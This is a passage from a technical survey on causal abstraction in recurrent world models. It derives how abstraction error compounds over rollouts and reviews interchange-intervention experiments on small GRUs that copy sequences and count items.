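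A world model meets some of the method's requirements. Rollouts take little enough compute to run in large numbers, and in Dreamer the predicted reward does not feed back into the hidden state, so it is a suitable target. But the guarantee of a unique solution does not apply, because a trained transition is not linear. The algorithm also uses linear maps and treats the distributions as Gaussian, which Kekić and colleagues acknowledge may be too restrictive for complex simulations. Both assumptions would fit poorly if a rollout could split between two very different futures and the actor reacted to each. And since each weight is tied to a particular timestep in a rollout of fixed length, a cause learned for a horizon of 10 would have to be learned again for a horizon of 12.

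## Theory: how abstraction error grows with the length of a rollout

A trained network rarely satisfies one-step consistency exactly. Over a rollout, the small mismatches at each step can fade, add up or compound, depending largely on how sensitive the high-level model is to errors in its own state.

### Abstraction error and model error

Take a quantity such as the ball's position and consider three values of it at step $k$. Let $v_k$ be the high-level model's prediction, $m_k = \pi_k(h_k)$ the value read from the world model's hidden state, and $s_k$ the true value in the environment after the same actions. Abstraction error is the gap between $v_k$ and $m_k$. Model error is the gap between $m_k$ and $s_k$. By the triangle inequality,

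$$|v_k - s_k| \le |v_k - m_k| + |m_k - s_k|$$

Anyone who uses the explanation to predict the real environment must therefore allow for both the abstraction error and the world model's own error, which can add up or cancel. Suppose the high-level model keeps a ball's velocity constant and predicts a final position of 10, while the world model slows the ball slightly and predicts 9.15. If the real ball has no friction and reaches 10, the errors cancel, and the high-level model predicts the environment correctly even though it is wrong about the network. If the real ball loses 4% of its velocity per step, it reaches only 8.38, and the abstraction error of 0.85 and the model error of 0.77 add up to 1.62. We therefore can't tell from real outcomes alone whether an explanation fits the network. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) makes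 the general point that a simplified model can be closer to reality than the model it simplifies.

Abstraction error is easier to measure than model error because an experimenter can run both the network and the high-level model from any state, as often as they like. Measuring model error requires data from the environment.

Errors can be added in this way only if the measure obeys the triangle inequality, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not. Rischel and Weichwald show this with a model of two air conditioners and a room temperature. They first delete the influence of one air conditioner, then of the other. With both machines at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. They also prove that the combined divergence can be arbitrarily large no matter how small the two parts are. Dreamer's training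 and targeted causal reduction both penalise this divergence, so low values at two successive stages don't guarantee a low value overall.

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. It measures how well an ideal observer could tell which of two distributions a sample came from. It runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always). In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have distances of 0.20 and 0.22, and the distance over both steps together is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

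### From one step to many

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest one-step mismatch on the hidden states that the rollout reaches:

$$\big|\pi_{t+1}\big(F(h,a)\big) - G\big(\pi_t(h),a\big)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose also that $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that one step of $G$ multiplies the distance between two high-level states by at most $L$. Write $d_k = |\pi_k(h_k) - v_k|$ for the abstraction error at step $k$. The high-level model starts from the network's own reading, so $d_0 = 0$. For the next step, we add and subtract $G(\pi_k(h_k),a_k)$, which is what the high-level model would predict if it started afresh from the network's current reading:

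$$d_{k+1} \le \underbrace{\big|\pi_{k+1}(F(h_k,a_k)) - G(\pi_k(h_k),a_k)\big|}_{\text{new error, at most } \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\big|G(\pi_k(h_k),a_k) - G(v_k,a_k)\big|}_{\text{old error, at most } L\,d_k}$$

So $d_1 \le \varepsilon$, $d_2 \le \varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, and in general

$$d_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

The value of $L$ makes little difference over a few steps and an enormous difference over many:

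| $L$ | Bound after 15 steps | Bound after 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 ε | 9.9 ε |
| 1 | 15 ε | 45 ε |
| 1.1 | 32 ε | 719 ε |

When $L < 1$, old errors in the high-level model shrink over time, and the total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is $10\varepsilon$ for $L = 0.9$. An example is a damped ball that settles at a resting place. When $L = 1$, old errors persist without growing, as in a model that stores a predicted outcome and copies it forward. When $L > 1$, the bound grows exponentially. A typical example is a ball near the top of a hump between two valleys, where a tiny error in position can change which valley it rolls into.

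If an experimenter edits the rollout and the edit gives both models matching values, the step count restarts at the edit. If the edit leaves a gap of $d$, that gap contributes up to $L^k d$ to the error after $k$ further steps. The value of $\varepsilon$ must also hold on the states that follow the edit.

### Why the constant belongs to the high-level model

Bounds on model error have the same form, but $L$ describes a different function. Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned transition. After one more step from the true state $s$ and the predicted state $\hat s$, the gap is $\hat f(\hat s) - f(s)$. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds and subtracts $f(\hat s)$. The old error then passes through $f$, so $L$ is the constant of the true dynamics, and the one-step error has to be small at the model's own predicted states. Adding and subtracting $\hat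 f(s)$ instead makes $L$ the constant of the learned transition, and the one-step error then matters only at true states. *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) states the bound with the learned predictor's constant, restricted to the inputs the predictor receives. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) also uses the constant of the dynamics model.

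For abstraction error, the only convenient choice is to pass the old error through the high-level model $G$, which can start from any reading. To use the network's constant instead, we would have to run the network from a hidden state that corresponds to $v_k$, but many hidden states have the same reading, and some may lie far from $h_k$.

A network whose dynamics are very sensitive to small changes can therefore still have an abstraction whose error grows slowly. For example, in a world model of colliding billiard balls, a tiny change in one ball's position soon alters every later collision. But if the balls lose no energy, a high-level model whose only variable is their total energy has $L = 1$, so its abstraction error grows at most linearly.

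A prediction about the environment needs both bounds. If the world model and the environment share the same state variables, then

$$|v_k - s_k| \le \varepsilon_A\,(1 + \dots + L_G^{k-1}) + c\,\varepsilon_M\,(1 + \dots + L_f^{k-1})$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_M$ are the one-step abstraction and model errors, $L_G$ is the constant of the high-level model, and $L_f$ is that of the true or learned dynamics. The factor $c$ converts an error in the state into an error in the high-level variable. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, include a factor of this kind in a similar bound, because the distance between two low-level states may be unrelated to the distance between their high-level values. At step 5 of a 10-step rollout, for instance, the reading $p + 5q$ can turn an error of 0.1 in the ball's state into an error of 0.51 in its predicted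 outcome.

### A ball that slowly loses speed

Suppose the world model multiplies the ball's velocity by 0.98 at every step, while the high-level model keeps it constant. Both models track position $p$ and velocity $q$, starting at $p = 0$, $q = 1$. The one-step mismatch is $0.02q$, which is at most 0.02. The high-level transition $(p, q) \to (p + q, q)$ can multiply the distance between two states by up to 1.618, the golden ratio.

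| | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the high-level model | 10 | 50 |
| Position in the world model | 9.15 | 31.8 |
| True error, position and velocity combined | 0.87 | 18.2 |
| Bound | 3.9 | 910 million |

The bound is correct at both steps but useless at step 50. It assumes that every step stretches the error by a factor of 1.618, which the ball's dynamics cannot do repeatedly. Over $i$ steps, a velocity gap of 1 becomes a position gap of $i$, so the stretch grows roughly like $i$ rather than $1.618^i$. Since $G$ is linear here, we can replace $L^i$ with the exact stretch over $i$ steps. The bound then falls to 0.97 at step 10 and 24.6 at step 50, both reasonably close to the actual error.

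The bound also depends on the variables' units, which set how much each variable counts in the distance. If a gap in velocity counts three times as much as a gap in position, $L$ falls to 1.18 and $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.06, and the bound on the position error at step 10 falls from 3.9 to 1.4. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the researcher, who may care about some variables more than others. Rischel and Weichwald object that researchers must then decide how important a high-level variable is when they have only just invented it.

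We can remove the amplification by changing the high-level variable. Suppose the high-level model contains only the predicted outcome at step 10, computed as $p + (10-t)q$. Its transition copies the outcome forward, so $L = 1$. But the one-step mismatch is now $0.02\,(9-t)\,q$, which is 0.18 at the first step and 0 at the last. The early mismatches are larger because a loss of velocity affects the position at every remaining step, and the predicted outcome includes that full effect immediately. The ten mismatches add up to 0.85, exactly the error in the final position. A low $L$ is therefore not an advantage in itself, because the sensitivity may appear in $\varepsilon$ instead.

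Experiments on model error suggest that large constants can be just as misleading in trained networks. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models that predict the states of 50 connected nodes. When every node connects to every other, the estimated amplification factor is 224.9, yet none of the three runs diverged, and the median error after 32 steps was the lowest of the seven kinds of graph tested. On scale-free graphs, which have a few highly connected hubs, the estimated factor is only 24.3, but all three runs diverged. One likely reason is that the factor uses the raw connection matrix, whereas the paper's typical network normalises that matrix and then squashes its activations.

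Another way to limit error is to limit how far the state can move. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) applies layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size, inside a world model that predicts the change in state. Each step can then move the expected state by only a limited distance, so over $H$ steps it can move at most $H$ times that distance. In one of the paper's tests, predicted states blew up after about 10 steps without normalisation but stayed bounded with it. The bound rules out exponential growth, although the predicted states may still be inaccurate.

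Ni and colleagues also stop each rollout when the next-state predictions from an ensemble of 100 models differ too much, which lets many rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps. An equivalent rule for an explanation would be simpler, because an experimenter can compute the one-step mismatch directly at every step and stop relying on the high-level model once the mismatch exceeds some threshold.

### Discrete variables and random transitions

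For a variable with a few discrete values, such as "goal" or "miss", it is more natural to count disagreements than to measure distances. Suppose the high-level model and the network agree on 98% of single steps. If errors are independent and nothing ever corrects them, the share of rollouts that still agree after 15 steps is

$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$$

If each step has an independent 2% chance of introducing a new error, about 74% of rollouts still agree with the abstraction after 15 steps, and 40% after 45 steps. Without the independence assumption, at least 70% must still agree after 15 steps, because at most $15 \times 2\% = 30\%$ of rollouts can contain an error. If the errors all fall on the same 2% of rollouts, 98% still agree.

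Correction has a larger effect. If the network corrects a wrong value with probability 0.2 at each step, agreement levels off at $0.2/(0.2 + 0.02)$, or about 91%. This is the discrete counterpart of $L < 1$. An imagined rollout has no observations to correct it, so corrections would have to come from the transition itself, for example if it moves nearby hidden states toward a few stable ones.

Random transitions allow a more general result. Rischel and Weichwald prove, for variables with finitely many values, that passing two distributions through the same random transition never increases the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. So if the one-step mismatch in this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ from every hidden state, the error after $k$ steps is at most $k\varepsilon$, without any Lipschitz constant in the bound.

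However, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the size of an error. Deterministic predictions of 9.99 and 10 are at distance 1, the maximum, just as 0 and 10 are. For a deterministic world model, the guarantee is useless unless the researcher first groups nearby values together. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the values are. But as Rischel and Weichwald point out, errors measured with this kind of distance simply add up only if the maps involved don't stretch distances, so the condition on $L$ is needed again.

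### Worst cases and averages

The bound above uses the largest mismatch, while experiments usually report an average. Published definitions of approximate abstraction differ on this point, and some of them mix the two:

| Measure | Across starting conditions | Across interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, deterministic models | Largest gap | Largest gap |
| Beckers and colleagues, probabilistic models | Average gap | Largest gap |
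| Rischel and Weichwald | Compares whole distributions | Pools the ways of carrying out each one, then takes the largest gap |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Average | Average |

In the strictest version, a high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if no permitted intervention, in any starting condition, produces a gap above $\alpha$. This guarantee suits safety-critical uses, but sampling can't verify it, because the samples may miss the worst hidden state. That state may also be one that doesn't matter in practice. Beckers and colleagues give the example of bringing a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. No ordinary heater would do this, so they also define a version that weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability.

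Geiger and colleagues' general definition uses a probability distribution over interventions and allows any statistic of the resulting gaps, such as a maximum, a percentile or a mean. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where the gap is either 0 or 1 and the statistic is the mean.

A mean depends on the states in the test, and a rollout may reach quite different ones. Suppose a ball starts at position 1 on a track and moves one position per step. In the world model it gets stuck at position 60, while the high-level model always moves it on. A one-step test that weights positions 1 to 100 equally gives 99% agreement. After 100 steps, though, every rollout from position 1 is wrong, because the ball has got stuck at position 60. The formula for independent errors would give 37% agreement.

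The average would have been more informative on the states that the rollout reaches. Once the ball is stuck, the network stays at position 60 and disagrees with the high-level model at every remaining step, so one-step agreement along the rollout is only 59%. The earlier proof also works for averages if we measure them on the right states. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the average mismatch over the hidden states that the network reaches at step $k$, including states that follow an edit. Then

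$$\mathbb{E}[d_{k+1}] \le \varepsilon_k + L\,\mathbb{E}[d_k]$$

A good average at the first step gives us $\varepsilon_0$ and leaves all the later terms unknown.

### Accuracy as a curve over the horizon

Experimenters who test a recurrent world model should therefore plot interchange intervention accuracy against $k$, the number of steps after the swap. Accuracy at step $k$ is the share of swaps where the value read from the network at that step matches the high-level prediction.

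The slowing ball shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. We start the ball at position 0, swap in a velocity drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and check whether the ball has passed the point $0.95k$ after $k$ steps. The high-level model, which assumes constant velocity, agrees with the world model on 96% of swaps at step 10, 88% at step 25 and 73% at step 50. The explanation and the network are the same in all three cases, so a paper could report any of these figures as the accuracy.

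An average over the whole horizon hides how agreement changes with rollout length. If agreement falls by 2% per step, from 98% at step 1 to 74% at step 15, the average is 85%. A constant 85% has the same average, but the explanation would then fail on the same share of swaps at every step. The shape of the curve can also help locate the fault. A steady geometric decline suggests a constant rate of uncorrected errors, and a plateau suggests correction. A sudden drop at one step suggests a specific fault, such as the transition overwriting the edited variable.

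The curve would be easier to interpret alongside a second curve that uses the same run as base and source, which shows how much agreement the models lose over time without any real intervention. For continuous variables, it would also help to report the size of the gap at each step, preferably with a high percentile as well as the mean. A yes-or-no outcome can hide a growing error until the two models fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, with the finish line at 9, the two models agree at step 10 for a ball of velocity 1, although they already differ by 0.85.

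### Predicting the endpoint directly

Li and colleagues avoid compounding errors over repeated steps by training a world model that compresses a whole sequence of actions into one vector and predicts the final observation in a single pass. The error is then $\delta_K$, the error of that one prediction at horizon $K$, with no sum of powers of $L$. As they acknowledge, this moves the difficulty to learning the prediction, because the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. On a simulated walking robot, the model's mean squared error rose from 3.7 at 100 steps, the longest horizon it was trained on, to 18.9 at 200.

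They also compared the direct model with a recurrent one on a simulated humanoid. They trained the recurrent model on horizons of up to 3 steps, as in its original publication, and also on horizons of up to 100. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted endpoint, in normalised units.

| Horizon | Direct model, trained up to 100 steps | Recurrent model, trained up to 100 steps | Recurrent model, trained up to 3 steps |
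|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.345 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.776 |
| 200 | 0.323 | 0.348 | 0.888 |

The model with the best one-step predictions has the worst predictions at 100 steps. Training over longer horizons removes about 93% of the recurrent model's disadvantage at 100 steps, so most of the benefit comes from training on distant endpoints rather than giving up recurrence. Li and colleagues attribute the poor long-range predictions to the one-step loss, which weights all transitions equally even though some affect the endpoint far more than others. Alignments fitted to single steps presumably have the same problem. An experimenter could instead fit $\pi_t$ and $G$ to predictions many steps ahead, though this would somewhat reduce one-step accuracy.

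The recurrent version has a clear advantage for causal abstraction because it still has a hidden state at every step. The direct model predicts step 10 without computing $h_5$, so it has no hidden state at step 5 to edit. It can predict step 5 from the first five actions alone, but that is a separate computation, and its training doesn't force the predictions for steps 5 and 10 to be consistent.

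Song and colleagues take an intermediate approach. Their world model predicts a whole chunk of future states in one pass, so it outputs the intermediate states, but no predicted state causes the next. Editing the predicted state at step 3 can change the reward predicted for that step but not any later state. An experimenter who treated the chunk as an ordinary rollout might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the edited variable. The computation that connects the steps happens inside the network's layers, so any alignment would have to be found there.

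A high-level model can also skip the intermediate steps, even if the network does not. For the slowing ball, the formula $p + 9.15q$ predicts the position after 10 steps almost exactly, avoiding the constant-velocity model's accumulated error. But it gives no prediction for step 7, and a horizon of 50 needs a new coefficient, 31.8. It is also closer to the trivial explanation, which is to run the network to the end and read off the result. The constant-velocity model is less accurate, but it applies at every horizon, and its growing error can be traced to the 2% velocity loss per step that it leaves out.

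## Controlled experiments: small recurrent networks that copy and count

An experimenter can write down the few algorithms that solve a copying or counting task. A trained network's model error on such a task is close to zero, so the experimenter only has to find out which algorithm fits the network and where the network's state holds that algorithm's variables.

Most of the networks in these experiments are gated recurrent units (GRUs), the kind of network that Dreamer uses for its transition $f$. A GRU computes a candidate state $u_t$ from the old state and the new input, and then mixes it with the old state:

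$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The update gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each hidden unit. At 0 the unit keeps its old value, and at 1 it takes the new one.

### Copying a sequence

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine symbols, with each symbol drawn at random from a set of 30. After a marker ends the input, the network outputs the sequence in order. At each output step it receives its own previous output as input, much as an imagined rollout runs on its own predictions. They trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1024 hidden units. All of them learned the task, although the smallest got only 95% of unseen sequences exactly right.

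Whatever the network retains about the sequence has to pass through the hidden state at the end of the input. An obvious high-level model has one variable per position, and the obvious guess is that each variable has its own subspace. To test this, Csordás and colleagues began with the output they wanted and built the two inputs from it. They picked each position with probability one half, put random symbols at the picked positions to make the base, and put random symbols at all the other positions to make the source. With positions 1 and 3 picked, the result might be:

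| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted output | b | d | a | c |
| Base input | x | d | y | c |
| Source input | b | k | a | m |

If the guess is right, copying the values in the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source state into the base state makes the network output b, d, a, c, a sequence that appeared in neither run. A single wrong symbol counts as a failure.

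Distributed alignment search supplies the rotation but doesn't determine which rotated dimensions belong to which position. An equal split might fit badly, because few sequences are long enough to have a ninth symbol and a network may well give the early positions more dimensions. Csordás and colleagues therefore also learn an assignment matrix with a row for each dimension, a column for each position and a spare column for dimensions that belong to none. Each row contains a single 1. This hard choice has no useful gradient, so training adds random noise to a set of learned scores, picks the highest, and computes gradients as if the choice had been smooth. The swap then works as usual, replacing the rotated coordinates marked by 1s in a position's column with their values from the source run.

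They also tried a high-level model whose variables are pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own last output as input, since it could look up the pair that starts with that symbol and output the pair's second symbol. Repeated symbols would need another mechanism. Each symbol belongs to two pairs, so each swap replaces two subspaces to change one symbol.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
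|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap of position subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap of pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Onion" edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The largest networks store each position in its own subspace. Networks of sizes 48 and 64 copy almost perfectly, but neither kind of subspace works at all in them.

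To test whether the search simply fails on small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained another set of GRUs that receive a blank symbol during output instead of their own last answer. At size 64 these also copied perfectly, and the same search now succeeded on 95% of pair swaps and 37% of position swaps. So the method can find subspaces in a network of that size when they exist. The comparison also shows that the feedback loop changes how the network stores the sequence. This is relevant to imagined rollouts because a rollout is the same sort of feedback loop.

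### A code made of magnitudes

The behavior of the update gates suggested what the small networks do. In a network with 1024 units, different groups of units close their gates abruptly at different positions. Each group keeps the symbol that was current when its gates closed, so every position gets its own subspace. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and at the same time.

Gradual closing writes each new symbol more faintly than the last. If we ignore the effect of the old state on $u_t$, the symbol from step $j$ ends up in the final state with weight

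$$z_j\,(1-z_{j+1})(1-z_{j+2})\cdots(1-z_L)$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence. With gate values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, three symbols get weights of 0.46, 0.19 and 0.05. They can all use the same units and the same directions, because their size tells them apart. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network reads it by peeling. The output layer picks the symbol with the largest weight, that symbol comes back as the next input, the network subtracts it from the state, and the next symbol is then the largest.

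They also built a stripped-down model of the process in which each symbol has 0.4 times the weight of the one before. Suppose there are only two symbols, coded as +1 and −1, and three positions. One number can then hold the whole sequence:

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3$$

| $h$ | −1.56 | −1.24 | −0.76 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
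| $x_2$ | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| $x_3$ | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + |

The sign of $h$ gives the first symbol. No threshold on $h$ gives the second, because $x_2$ changes back and forth as $h$ rises. Swapping $h$ between two runs would replace all three symbols at once. A network with 64 units has more directions, but every position uses the same ones, so a direction that picks up the symbol from one timestep also picks up the symbols from the others. We can still recover $x_2$ by subtracting $x_1$ from $h$ and taking the sign of the remainder. We can also edit $x_2$ by adding 0.8 to $h$, which changes it from −1 to +1 and leaves the other two symbols unchanged.

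The onion edit in the table of results does the same thing in a trained network. To replace the symbol at position $j$, it adds a scaled difference of two vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

Each symbol has a learned vector $E$, and each hidden unit has its own learned $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. The term $\gamma^j$ lets the scale shrink exponentially with position. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the decay, accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

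The rows of that table are not quite comparable. A position swap changes about half the sequence and an onion edit changes one symbol, so it is fairer to compare the onion edit with pair swaps, which scored 1% at size 64. The onion edit also has an advantage over both kinds of swap, because the experimenter supplies the old and new symbols, whereas an interchange intervention uses only two hidden states. A probe that peels off the layers in order can supply the missing symbols. It correctly decoded 97% of whole sequences from the 64-unit networks, compared with 1% for a linear probe and 4% for a small non-linear network that decoded all positions at once. With the peeling probe, an interchange of one onion layer is equivalent to the additive edit.

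Small networks probably learn this code because they are short of room. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, too many for each to have a clearly separate direction among 64 units, but an onion code needs only 30 directions at nine magnitudes. The onion edit also works in the largest networks, where position subspaces fit perfectly. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates there also close in order, so a separate decay rate for each unit can imitate them. Two quite different alignments can therefore both score above 90% on the same network.

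### Counting up and down

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a task that psychologists have used with people whose language lacks number words. The network sees between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and has to produce one response per item followed by an end symbol. The data contain no numerals. In the main version, the Multi-Object task, there are three kinds of items and a separate symbol for responses. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and the networks had to exceed 99% accuracy on a test that included them before being analyzed. Some networks were GRUs and others were LSTMs, an older gated design that carries two state vectors.

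Two short programs solve the task. Up-Down keeps one number, the Count. It adds 1 for each item, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops at 0. Up-Up keeps a Demo Count of the items and a Response Count of the responses, and stops when they are equal. Both also have a Phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. The programs behave identically on ordinary inputs, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

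For each swap, Grant and colleagues run the base sequence to a random step $t$ and the source sequence to an independently chosen step $u$, exchange the subspace, and let the network continue from $t$. Either step can fall among the items or among the responses. Suppose the source run has included three items so far, and the base run has included one item and one response, so it is about to stop. Swapping the Count replaces 0 with 3, so Up-Down predicts three more responses. Swapping the Demo Count replaces 1 with 3, and since the Response Count is already 1, Up-Up predicts two more. They used 10,000 swaps to fit each rotation and 1,000 to test it. They counted a swap as correct only if the network got every remaining symbol right, excluding those the task chooses at random.

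| Multi-Object task, rotation | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Response Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Up-Down fits both kinds of network much better than Up-Up. Up-Up would probably score even lower if the two programs made different predictions for every swap. They make the same predictions when both runs are still processing items, because neither run has started its response and so the Demo Count equals the Count.

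Correlation would have been a poor way to locate the Count. In an LSTM with 20-dimensional states, two units correlated strongly with the Count, but swapping both of them produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time.

The Count is also less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swap accuracy declines fairly smoothly as the numbers get larger and as the gap between the old and new values widens. Grant and colleagues compare this to people, who also do worse with larger numbers but, unlike the swaps, do better when two numbers are far apart. Training may contribute, because a network that counts to 15 also passes through 3, so it processes small numbers far more often.

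Small transformers trained on the same task have no such Count to edit. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state after the first of two layers with one from another sequence, and the network still gave its original answer 96% of the time. The network recomputes the total at every step from the symbols it has seen. A single edit to the latest state of a transformer world model might fail for the same reason, even if the model uses the variable the edit targets.

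### An item stored once and a count rewritten at every step

A copied symbol has one value from the moment it enters the state until the network outputs it. An experimenter can therefore wait for the end of the input and look for all nine values in a single vector. The Count changes with every symbol, so its alignment has to hold at many different steps, and the network has to go on updating whatever value the experimenter swaps in. In the notation of one-step consistency, with a map $\pi$ that is the same at every step,

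$$\pi\big(F(h,\text{item})\big) = \pi(h) + 1, \qquad \pi\big(F(h,\text{response})\big) = \pi(h) - 1$$

The swaps test both requirements. Because $t$ and $u$ are independent, a 3 from the third step of one run has to work as a 3 at the ninth step of another. If the network encoded the same number differently at different steps, the map would have to depend on the step, and the single rotation would fail. Each response after the swap tests the update rule again. In Up-Down, errors neither grow nor decay, so a swapped value that is off by one produces one response too many or too few.

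A held edit would also affect the two kinds of variable differently. Setting the third symbol of a stored sequence repeatedly, until the network outputs it, should have the same effect as setting it once. Holding the Count at 3 would keep it from reaching 0, so Up-Down would respond forever.

Other variables last for only a step or two. In binary addition, the carry from one column matters for the next and can then disappear, so an experimenter who edits the right subspace at the wrong step will see no effect. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) searches for such variables by swapping many candidate parts of the network, possibly from several timesteps, recording how each swap changes the output, and matching this record to the changes that the algorithm predicts. On four-bit addition with a GRU, this method located the carries accurately. Using its results to narrow distributed alignment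 search gave the same accuracy as the full search in less than a third of the time.

An alignment found in one network may not fit another trained on a similar task. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, fitted rotations that swap a number between two networks. GRUs trained to reproduce a count, round it to the nearest multiple of 3, or take its remainder after division by 4 all have a numeric variable that can be swapped within the same network. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so these networks evidently encode numbers differently.

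### A looser map fits both programs

In the Same-Object version of the counting task, items and responses share one symbol, and the result for GRUs is no longer clear. Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a more flexible map, $X(h+b)$, where $X$ is an invertible symmetric matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. Unlike a rotation, this map does not have to keep the variables' subspaces perpendicular to each other.

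| Same-Object task | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Response Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, rotation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GRU, linear map | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, linear map | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With the linear map, every program fits, including two that differ on what the network tracks. The same happens in the Multi-Object GRUs, where the linear map raises both Up-Up counts to 0.92.

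A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network runs Up-Down on a number $c$, and its state also contains a leftover record $m$ of how many items it saw, which never affects the output. The base run has had five items and two responses, so $c = 3$ and $m = 5$, and the source run has $m = 4$. Up-Up predicts that after a swap of the Demo Count the network will give $4 - 2 = 2$ more responses. Swapping $m$ alone does not change the output, and no other rotation of the two coordinates gives the right answer in general. But a linear map can use $m$ and $c - m$ as its coordinates. The swap then replaces $m = 5$ with 4 and keeps $c - m$ at −2, which converts back to $c = 2$. The network gives two more responses, as Up-Up predicts, and the prediction would hold for every such swap. The swap works because the map carries the change in $m$ over to $c$, although the network itself never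 uses $m$.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives a name to features that imitate a proposed variable through a causally unrelated pathway, and finds that linear maps pick them up. In an example from grammar, a map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A linear map can't fit just any program, however. When Grant and colleagues plotted the states of a Same-Object GRU, the pattern resembled neither program. The state moves along a line during the items, jumps back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, and moves in the same direction again during the responses, at a speed that depends on the number of items. They turned this pattern into a third program, Increment-Up. After five items, for instance, each response advances its progress variable a fifth of the way to the end. With the linear map, that variable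 reached 89% in the Same-Object GRU and 72% in a Multi-Object one. Both figures are below Up-Down's, which is a little awkward because Increment-Up was modelled on the plot and Up-Down doesn't resemble it. Grant and colleagues conclude only that Count and Phase are recoverable from the state of the Same-Object GRUs, and don't claim that those networks run Up-Down.

Limiting the subspace to one dimension per variable restores some of the contrast. In the Multi-Object GRUs, the linear map still reached 0.94 for the Count but only 0.76 for the Demo Count. In the Same-Object GRUs, it scored 0.68 for the Count, 0.51 for the Demo Count and 0.89 for the Response Count, which does not clearly favour either program.

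### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange intervention test as an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The test then can't show which algorithm a network uses. The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always give different hidden states, that at every layer some hidden state produces each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

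The idea behind such a construction is simple. Relabel the hidden state for each input $x$ as a pair, $(v(x), x)$, where $v(x)$ is the value that the algorithm's variable takes on that input. A swap from another input $x'$ produces the pair $(v(x'), x)$. If the two values are equal, this is the label of the original state, and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, the pair is one that no ordinary run produces, so the map can assign it to any spare hidden state. We choose one from which the network happens to output what the algorithm predicts. Every swap now succeeds, but only because whoever built the map had already worked out all the answers. (The map for a rollout that runs the world model to the end and reads off the result is a similar trick.)

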